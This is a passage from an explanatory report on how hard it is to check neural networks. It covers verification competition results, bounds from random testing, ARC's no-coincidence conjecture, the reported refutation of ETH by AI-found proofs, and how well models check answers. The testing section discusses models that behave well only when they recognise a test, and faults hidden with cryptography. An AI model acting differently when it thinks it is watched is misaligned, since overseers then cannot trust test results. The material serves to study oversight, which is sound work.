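| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Limited changes to the pixels leave the label the same | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Katz and colleagues studied the aircraft networks in 2017. Some of the original verification runs took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 questions with a limit of under two minutes per question.

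The networks built from 3-SAT formulas use almost the same construction as the hardness proof for ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100, including 50 with no violating input. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows with size, because the formulas had at most 100 variables. But it shows that even a network taken from a hardness proof may be easy to check if it is small.

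The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about VGG-16 but only 61.5 per cent of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Attention multiplies values together and passes them through curved functions, which are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU units are. The transformer set was also harder because its designers had removed the questions that a simple method could settle.

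How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units, which makes its properties harder to prove. The two leading tools still settled all 120 questions in a set built from such networks, but another tool settled only 33.

### What the 93.8 per cent leaves out

The score is not an estimate of how many networks in use can be verified. Participants voted on which questions to include in the main track, and developers may tune their tools for those questions. Almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these. Without these questions, its share falls to 90.9 per cent.

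SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without splitting any cases, so its results show how much of the work requires branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. On these questions, simple methods were much better at finding counterexamples than at proving that none exist.

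Some harder questions come from image classifiers trained to be robust. Ladner and colleagues describe a run of the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994, or 5 per cent. For one type of network, making the layers wider raised the share of unfinished questions from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent.

Training these networks to be robust also makes them less accurate. One of them labels 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove that the correct label survives small pixel changes for only 66.0 per cent. A network of the same type, trained to withstand changes up to four times as large, labels only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label survives changes of that size for 35.5 per cent.

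The competition's organisers also trust a tool's report that a property holds. They run the network on each claimed counterexample, but they do not yet require a proof for such a report. Ladner and colleagues name requiring these proofs as a long-term goal. In the main track, the organisers marked 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

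No one can detect a false "holds" without finding a counterexample or knowing the answer in advance. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the competition winner. But the designers of the questions had removed those for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well.

Rounding causes a smaller problem. Many verifiers are designed for exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of each step. A property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic could therefore fail in the program people run.

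### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion, almost 1,300 times as many. Some openly released models have since passed a trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their latest models.

Bounds also tend to become looser as they pass through more layers, so the verifier has to split the problem into more cases. This is a limit of current methods, and the hardness theorem does not determine whether a better method could handle the large networks developers train.

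The properties differ even more than the sizes. "No small change to this image alters its label" is easy to write down, but nobody has an equivalent specification for most of what a language model does. The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far the existing approach reaches. In one set of questions, the task is to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot:

1. A language model converts a question into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30.
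2. The designers produce many rephrasings of the question and draw the smallest box around their positions in the resulting 30-dimensional space.
3. The verifier tries to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units classifies every point in the box correctly.

Such a proof covers the small network but not the language model that supplies the numbers, nor a new rephrasing that falls outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which is more realistic than verifying the larger systems themselves.

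### What clean tests can establish

Random testing works for a network of any size, and the tester does not need to see its weights. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs that people give it, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small and drops below 5 per cent once pn exceeds about 3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

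Three million tests without a failure put the failure rate below about one in a million. That still allows about 1,000 failures in a billion uses, which might be acceptable if a failure is a misspelt name, but not if it could kill people. One failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

The bound also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. A person judging one answer per minute would need almost six years without a break to judge three million.

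### When test results stop applying

The inputs may change after testing. If each input is at most k times as common in use as in the tests, the limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure rises to 3k/n. With k = 100, three million such tests give a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses. If people start giving the system a kind of input that the tests never included, there is no such k, and the tests provide no limit.

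Developers can also spoil a test set by reusing it. If they retrain a system on the inputs it failed and then rerun the same tests, a clean result may show only that the system has learned those cases. They need new tests for the calculation to apply.

A low average failure rate also gives little protection against an adversary who can easily find the failures. SoundnessBench, one set of questions in the competition, includes counterexamples designed to be hard for the usual step-by-step search to find. SuperSimple, which relies on that search, found none. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 questions and Vibecheck for 39. Better methods can therefore find some faults that standard attacks miss, at least in networks with about 1.7 million parameters. But if someone has used cryptography to hide a fault, as in the results that Großmann cites,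 there may be no efficient way to find it.

A model that recognises tests is a harder problem still. Test prompts often differ from real ones, for example by using invented companies or describing unusually neat situations. If a model behaves well whenever it notices such signs, three million tests without a failure measure only its behaviour when it notices the signs. Testers could draw inputs from real use and make the surroundings look the same, which would restore the bound if the model could not tell the difference. This is difficult for dangerous actions, because a realistic test has to give the model an apparent opportunity to do harm without letting it do any.

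### Estimating failures without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a method between proof and testing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains why ARC distrusts samples of a model's behaviour. Training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Nobody has optimised the distribution of users' questions in this way, so ARC is willing to learn by sampling about the questions but not about the model.

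ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher gives an example from number theory. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and the other 480 score −1, their total is +40, and sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores balance and are unrelated to each other, so the 1,000 checked numbers shift it only to 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which someone could point out to improve the estimate.

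The same idea applies to the network with units P and Q. If x and y are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, P averages 1 and Q averages 1/6, so the output averages 5/6. This calculation doesn't require running the network. For larger networks, ARC passes averages and other statistics from layer to layer, much as a verifier passes bounds.

ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic method is at least as good as sampling when results are averaged over random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental support for one case, untrained plain layered networks with very wide layers and random weights. In ARC's earlier work on estimating the probability of rare outputs, methods using a model's internals also beat naive sampling, according to a summary of the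 talk *Low probability estimation*.

Trained networks are the important case, and they are not random, because training adds structure that an estimator has to take into account. ARC hopes to detect this structure as it appears during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. This would require a mathematical definition of the behaviour to avoid, which the researcher calls the most neglected part of ARC's plans.

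### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan assumes that when a network has a surprising property, there is a reason for it that someone can write down and check. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this assumption into a conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture is based on an informal principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

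The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit
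- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. Suppose n is 10 and the circuit shuffles all 30-bit strings at random. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so on average this happens 1,024 times. The chance that it never happens, as P requires, is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

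Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in ten zeros always produces an output that ends in ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a short explanation, though perhaps a much less obvious one.

Deciding exactly which circuits have property P is coNP-hard. Given any ordinary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits. It leaves all three blocks unchanged if D outputs 1 on the first block, and flips every bit of the last block if D outputs 0. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. ARC states this the wrong way round in a footnote, but the construction works. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. ARC asks for much less,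 since V only has to reject 99 per cent of random circuits.

V can therefore accept a false claim. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no apparent pattern. ARC estimates that it has property P with a probability of about 37 per cent. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, but it may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't. ARC calls the explanations heuristic arguments because they make a claim plausible without proving it.

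This limits how much the conjecture would help an overseer. It restricts V's mistakes only on random circuits, so an adversary might still build a circuit with a convincing explanation and a hidden failure. It also would guarantee only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that their code reveals nothing more than their behaviour does. ARC accepts that studying the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless, which is one reason it wants to watch the network during training.

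### Where the conjecture stands

The conjecture has no known proof or refutation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance. Researchers might still find a checker that seems to work. ARC reports that some researchers share its intuition and others do not.

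The conjecture also depends on property P being rare. ARC researcher Jacob Hilton has written that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had P, though he considers this very unlikely. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

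Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, bring the question closer to AI by replacing random circuits with wide neural networks with random weights. They prove that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only if that amount is subtracted from its output. Networks that meet this condition behave enough like random functions for a surprising property to count as a coincidence.

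The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has said that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks can be explained in this sense, and to change its research direction. It has also had little practical success so far. In ARC's account of its current work, a researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

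## How firm the hardness assumptions are

The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, would make checking easier. Most theorems about the difficulty of checking also depend on conjectures, such as P ≠ NP. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of one of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which computer scientists had used for 27 years.

### What each limit assumes

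| Assumption | Limits on checking that depend on it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will do harm. Some questions about transformers that read texts of any length need exponential memory. | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time method can decide, for every ReLU network, whether some input makes it fail. | Open, but most researchers believe it |
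| NP ≠ coNP | No type of short certificate covers every safe ReLU network. | Open, and a stronger claim than P ≠ NP |
| ETH | In the worst case, checking a ReLU network takes time exponential in its number of units. | Refuted by two machine-checked proofs that specialists are examining |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | The same limit, with a slightly smaller exponent. | Open |
| Cryptographic assumptions | Some models have faults that no efficient test can find, or harmful prompts that no efficient filter can recognise. | Open, though AI companies have reported weaknesses in some systems |

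Cryptographic assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but those formulas might be rare. A cipher is secure only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

Experts never trusted all these assumptions equally. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces estimates that Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, made before the refutations. Williams gave P ≠ PSPACE a 90 per cent chance of being true, P ≠ NP 80 per cent, ETH 70 per cent and NEXP ≠ coNEXP only 20 per cent. The last is the counterpart of NP ≠ coNP for certificates of exponential length. NP could still differ from coNP if NEXP and coNEXP were equal, so this estimate does not mean that he expected short safety certificates to exist. But it shows that a leading expert can believe P ≠ NP and still doubt that "for all" claims lack certificates at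 every scale.

### The refutation of ETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2ᵋⁿ steps, up to a constant factor. The hypothesis allows large improvements on trying all 2ⁿ assignments. For example, an algorithm that took 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps would not refute it, because a refutation must rule out every positive ε, including those smaller than 1/10.

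*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic both count the satisfying assignments of a formula in 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n) steps, where O hides a constant factor. They work for 3-SAT and for any other fixed limit on clause length. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

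The exponent falls very slowly relative to n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables would still be n, which is no better than trying every assignment. It would reach n/2 at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

### How the algorithm gains

Anthropic's algorithm does not search for a satisfying assignment. It treats the number of satisfying assignments as one enormous sum and finds a cheaper way to add it up. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, analyses the method, which works roughly like this:

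1. The algorithm divides the work into K parts. Each part has a table of values, and every two parts share a string of bits on which they must agree.
2. It rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, chosen so that each term is cheap to calculate.
3. For each term, it combines the tables in whatever order suits that term.
4. It merges groups of parts into larger ones and applies the same method to those.

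The order of calculation can matter even with three parts. If each pair shares a string with N possible values, trying all combinations takes N³ steps. The sum can also be computed by multiplying three N × N matrices and then doing one short addition, which takes fewer than N³ steps with fast matrix multiplication.

A simple identity shows how signs help to separate the parts. Let s be 1 if a bit in one part is 0 and −1 if that bit is 1, and define t the same way for a bit in another part. Then (1 + st)/2 equals 1 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ. Each term multiplies the contributions of s and t, so the algorithm can add up each part separately. This doesn't reduce the work for a single pair of bits, because two terms replace two cases. The algorithm reduces the work by using larger identities that handle many tests at once.

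Each level of merging squares K and multiplies the running-time exponent per shared bit by about 0.71. Majdoddin estimates that this exponent has to fall to around 1/10,000 its value for exhaustive search to beat the best known methods on general 3-SAT formulas. That takes about 27 levels. If K starts at 2, squaring it that many times gives a number with 40 million digits.

### Who has checked the proofs

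According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October, and Lean accepted it the next day. Anthropic says its own model reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's theorem gives a slightly weaker running-time bound than the paper but still refutes ETH.

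Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising an independent examination. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three specialists spent ten days making the proof more readable before OpenAI released it, but that no human had yet checked all the material.

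OpenAI's choice of reviewers drew criticism. An advisory panel that OpenAI had set up recommended that AI companies not pick individuals for early access to results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel was concerned about unequal access, biased selection and companies using the reviewers' reputations to gain credibility.

Brunner and colleagues call ETH false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes that the algorithms refute it if the reported bounds hold. In early December, Eurasia Review still described the algorithms as claims. But two machine-checked proofs are strong evidence, and the main remaining risk is that a formal statement does not mean what readers think it does.

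Checking the proofs will not necessarily explain them. Impagliazzo told AFP (in an interview published in The Standard) that he would have preferred a human to make the discovery and explain the thinking behind it.

### Sizes at which the algorithms would help

Both companies state that nobody is meant to run these algorithms. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula would have to be before they beat the best known methods:

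| Algorithm | Type of formula | Size needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | About 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | About 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | About 2 to the power 2.2 trillion variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | About 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables |
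| OpenAI's main version | Any 3-SAT formula | At least 2 to the power 10.9 billion variables |

Even the smallest of these, 2⁴²⁰, has 127 digits. OpenAI's main version is exhaustive search at sizes below the one in the last row, according to a calculation by Szeider that Majdoddin cites.

Majdoddin also proves that better constants cannot make Anthropic's approach practical. A "grid" algorithm arranges the parts in a rectangular grid at each level and merges them along it. No grid algorithm that uses Anthropic's translation from formulas gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, at least in a model that counts the main term of the running time. The proof doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, but Majdoddin estimates that it would still need about 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ clauses after improvements that he could justify but not prove.

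These figures come from a preprint that Majdoddin wrote with Claude models, under his direction, within days of the announcements. Another researcher, Tulsyan, independently obtained the same 2³³⁸⁵⁸ figure for Anthropic's published algorithm. A different kind of algorithm could be faster than the 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ limit allows.

The new algorithms do not obviously help with neural networks either. Checking a ReLU network with N units takes at most 2ᴺ linear programs, one for each on/off pattern. Translating the network into a formula adds variables for the arithmetic on every weight. With about N² weights, the exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows roughly like N² divided by a slowly growing factor, which is worse than the exponent of N for linear programming.

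### The hypotheses that replace ETH

More than 800 papers relied on ETH to show that a problem has no fast algorithm, according to a count by Anthropic that Geekweek reported. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

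Brunner and colleagues show that most of this work needs only small changes. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH states that for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2 to the power L¹⁻ᵋ steps. It rules out an exponent of L⁰·⁹⁹ but permits L/log L. The new algorithms divide the exponent by less than a logarithm, so they are consistent with SH.

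Several researchers had proposed Weak ETH, a hypothesis that makes the same claim for 3-SAT but measures formulas by their number of variables. Brunner and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses are equivalent. This is difficult to prove because a formula with few variables can have very many clauses. Their proof splits such a formula into many formulas with fewer clauses, so that every solution of the original satisfies exactly one of them.

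They then show which lower bounds SH restores. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a problem of size n, where n is about sᵇ, SH rules out algorithms that solve the problem in 2 to the power n¹ᐟᵇ⁻ᵋ steps, for any ε > 0. One example is finding a round trip that visits every junction exactly once on a map where roads never cross. The known reduction turns a formula of size s into a map with about s² junctions. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, while SH rules out exponents such as n⁰·⁴⁹.

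The same theorem restores a limit on checking neural networks. The earlier reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLU units, so b is 1. Under SH, no method can decide, for every network with N units, whether that network is safe within 2 to the power N⁰·⁹⁹ steps, even if that number is multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size.

SH does not restore bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor. One such bound is for a problem on a k × k grid of points, some of them joined by lines. The task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are joined. Trying all choices takes about kᵏ steps, or 2 to the power k log k. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than k log k, but SH cannot rule out an exponent of k. Szeider therefore proposes assuming the old bound for this problem directly. Molter instead recovers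 many such bounds from an older assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which states that no algorithm can always find a clique of k people among n in a fixed power of n steps times any computable function of k.

None of these hypotheses rules out faster algorithms at practical sizes. SH would allow an algorithm that took exactly 2 to the power n/log n steps, which would solve a 1,000-variable formula in about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The exponent n/log n is smaller than n⁰·⁹⁹ for every n between 3 and about 2⁹⁹⁶, even though SH permits the first and forbids the second.

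Another unexpected result could still refute SH. Majdoddin proves that a restricted type of Anthropic's method, with two evenly balanced merges, cannot refute SH, but leaves open whether merges that link three or more groups could. Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails.

### VP ≠ VNP and confidence in P ≠ NP

In the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, AI systems established a limit on computation instead of finding a faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's result is that computing the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least exp(c(log n)⁴ᐟ³) operations, for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

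These bounds outgrow every polynomial, but slowly. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound for a table with 1,000 rows and columns would be about 517,000 operations, which is fewer than the table's million entries.

The result rules out one way to prove P = NP. Counting the solutions of a formula reduces to computing a permanent, so an efficient enough arithmetic method for permanents would have made every problem in NP easy. But VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

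Proving P ≠ NP means ruling out every possible fast algorithm. Computational Complexity (2026) points out that an algorithm need not search, and might find cliques in a network of friendships from some odd pattern in numbers computed from the network. Anthropic's way of counting solutions shows that this concern is realistic.

According to Aaronson, the new proofs compress a calculation and then use diagonalisation, the type of argument Turing used for the halting problem. He thinks this should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified that barrier in the 1990s, when they showed that a common type of argument cannot establish strong limits on Boolean circuits if certain cryptography is secure. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the results may bring a solution to P versus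 NP closer but will probably need to be combined with new approaches.

Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has passed three independent proof checkers. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96 per cent after these proofs. The changes are small because ETH is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and VP ≠ VNP concerns a more restricted kind of computation.

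### Cryptographic assumptions

The refutation of ETH did not break any encryption in use. A formula that describes an attack on a cipher has far fewer than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so the new algorithms give no advantage. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result is not a security threat, but that later extensions might require stronger encryption.

Other discoveries have raised more immediate concerns. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards for post-quantum encryption, which is supposed to resist quantum computers. Experts say the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Two days later, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks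 to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Weaker cryptography can both help and harm AI oversight. If someone uses a cipher to hide a fault in a model, breaking the cipher could help a tester find the fault. But many safeguards around AI systems, such as access controls and protected logs, also depend on cryptography. Each theorem about undetectable faults assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard, so a weakness in one cryptographic system need not affect all the theorems.

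### What a proof about P and NP would change

The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the NP-completeness and coNP-completeness results for neural networks, because these are theorems about reductions. Claims that use ETH to show that checking takes exponential time need to be restated under SH, with a smaller exponent. ETH concerned only the time needed to solve formulas, not the length of certificates, so whether every safe network has a short certificate is still an open question.

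A proof that P = NP would have much larger consequences, because it would mean that some polynomial-time method could take any ReLU network with an exact specification and either find a failing input or establish that none exists. The method could also expose faults hidden by ordinary cryptography, though attackers could use it to find failing inputs too. However, it might take n¹⁰⁰ steps, and the proof might show that the method exists without providing it.

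Levin described a partial remedy in 1973. His search runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks every answer they output. If P = NP, it finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever there is one, although the constant factor could be enormous. If there is none, no answer ever passes the check. The search could therefore find a system's failures but could not confirm that the system has none.

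A proof that P ≠ NP would establish unconditionally that no polynomial-time method can correctly decide the safety of every ReLU network. It would not settle whether every safe network has a short certificate, because NP could still equal coNP. It also would not establish that secure cryptography exists or that the networks developers train are hard to check. It might not rule out a method that takes n to the power log n steps, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

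Neither proof would affect Turing's theorem or Rice's theorem, or supply a specification for honesty.

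## Whether AI systems check better than they solve

Whether AI systems check better than they solve is a question for experiments, because P versus NP concerns the best possible algorithms, while a language model checks with whatever procedure it picked up in training. For example, a short program can check a completed Sudoku, but Song, Zhang and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that only models with about 70 billion parameters gained much from checking their own solutions to 4 × 4 puzzles.

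### Two meanings of the gap

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Researchers measure it in different ways, which can give opposite results.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then checks its own work and approves 50 of the 60 right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. It has approved 60 answers in all, and 83 per cent of them are right. Song and colleagues define the gap as the rise in accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent, so a large gap means that checking works. They also report a relative gap, which divides the rise by the room for improvement (40 points here).

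*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "generation-verification gap" in a different sense. A model answers each question many times, and the gap is the share of questions with at least one right answer minus the share for which the checker picks a right one. A large gap therefore means that the checker often fails to pick a right answer when the model has produced one.

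Comparing a checker's accuracy with a solver's can also mislead. If the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, a checker that approves all 100 will also be right 60 per cent of the time, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Sudoku, school mathematics and trivia

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once.

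On school and competition mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model, when the model reasoned before giving a score. Nearly every method failed to improve the smallest models. A given checker also helped less when the answers came from a stronger model, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

The benefit of self-checking changed more abruptly with model size on Sudoku. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 per cent of 288 puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised this by 17 percentage points. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1 per cent and gained nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that training data contains many examples of mathematics being checked but very few of Sudoku being checked.

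The largest Qwen model answered 41 per cent of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, but no model gained even one point on them. Song and colleagues had expected this, because recognising the right name seems to take the same knowledge as producing it.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

Later work complicates that explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.

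OpenAI's GPT 5.4 shows the same pattern on real facts. When asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, it was right half the time. But when given a score to check, it accepted the true score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a false one 88 per cent of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, a model that judges the two scores independently at these rates would accept only the true score 70 per cent of the time, only the false one 2.4 per cent of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

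Both studies can be right, because Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, whereas the scores in the basketball test came from outside the model. A model that misremembers a score will probably find the same score plausible when it checks. The gap between recall and recognition also depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Models were good at both for recent share prices and poor at both for old lottery numbers.

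Models checking an answer can accept one that is correct only for a different time. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held a music chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model may therefore be unreliable at checking whether a report is up to date.

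### Choosing among a hundred answers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and had it answer each question 100 times. The model's first answer was right 68.4 per cent of the time on average, but for 91.9 per cent of questions at least one of the 100 answers was right. When the model chose among its answers by checking them itself, it did no better than its first answer. Weaver, their system for combining 33 other models as checkers, chose a right answer 87.7 per cent of the time.

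Weaver estimates how reliable each checker is largely from how often the checkers agree, and needs correct labels for only about 1 per cent of the questions. If the checkers' errors are independent, two that agree more often than by chance must both be responding to whether the answer is right. But checkers that make the same mistakes will also agree, and Weaver will then overestimate their reliability.

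The figure of 91.9 per cent probably overstates what the model could solve. Some of the questions are multiple-choice, and 100 guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.

On harder tasks, too, AI systems produce right answers that go unused. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect checker, choosing among all the attempts by systems on the leaderboard, could find a successful one for 98.9 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work. Ordinary model judges often cannot pick out the successful attempts because they give good and bad ones the same score.

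*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covers 37 models and nine kinds of task. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in a different family check them. Better solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or closely related models.

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains from self-checking, which is that some models already check their work while solving and so have less to gain from checking again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of answers by Qwen3 models, which had been trained to reason, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of answers by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A small gain therefore need not mean that a model checks badly.

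### Models that criticise their own answers

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to review it without outside feedback. Stechly and colleagues later found that GPT-4 did worse at planning and graph colouring when it criticised its own answers, but much better when a sound external program checked them. Many people concluded from these results that models could not check themselves at all.

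That conclusion no longer holds for tasks with explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to solve satisfiability problems and then revise their answers without tools or hints. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent for Mistral Large. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 per cent of the problems.

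On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a wrong answer to a right one on 12.75 per cent of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25 per cent. Across the benchmark's subtasks, revision helped more where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though language models rated how verifiable each subtask was.

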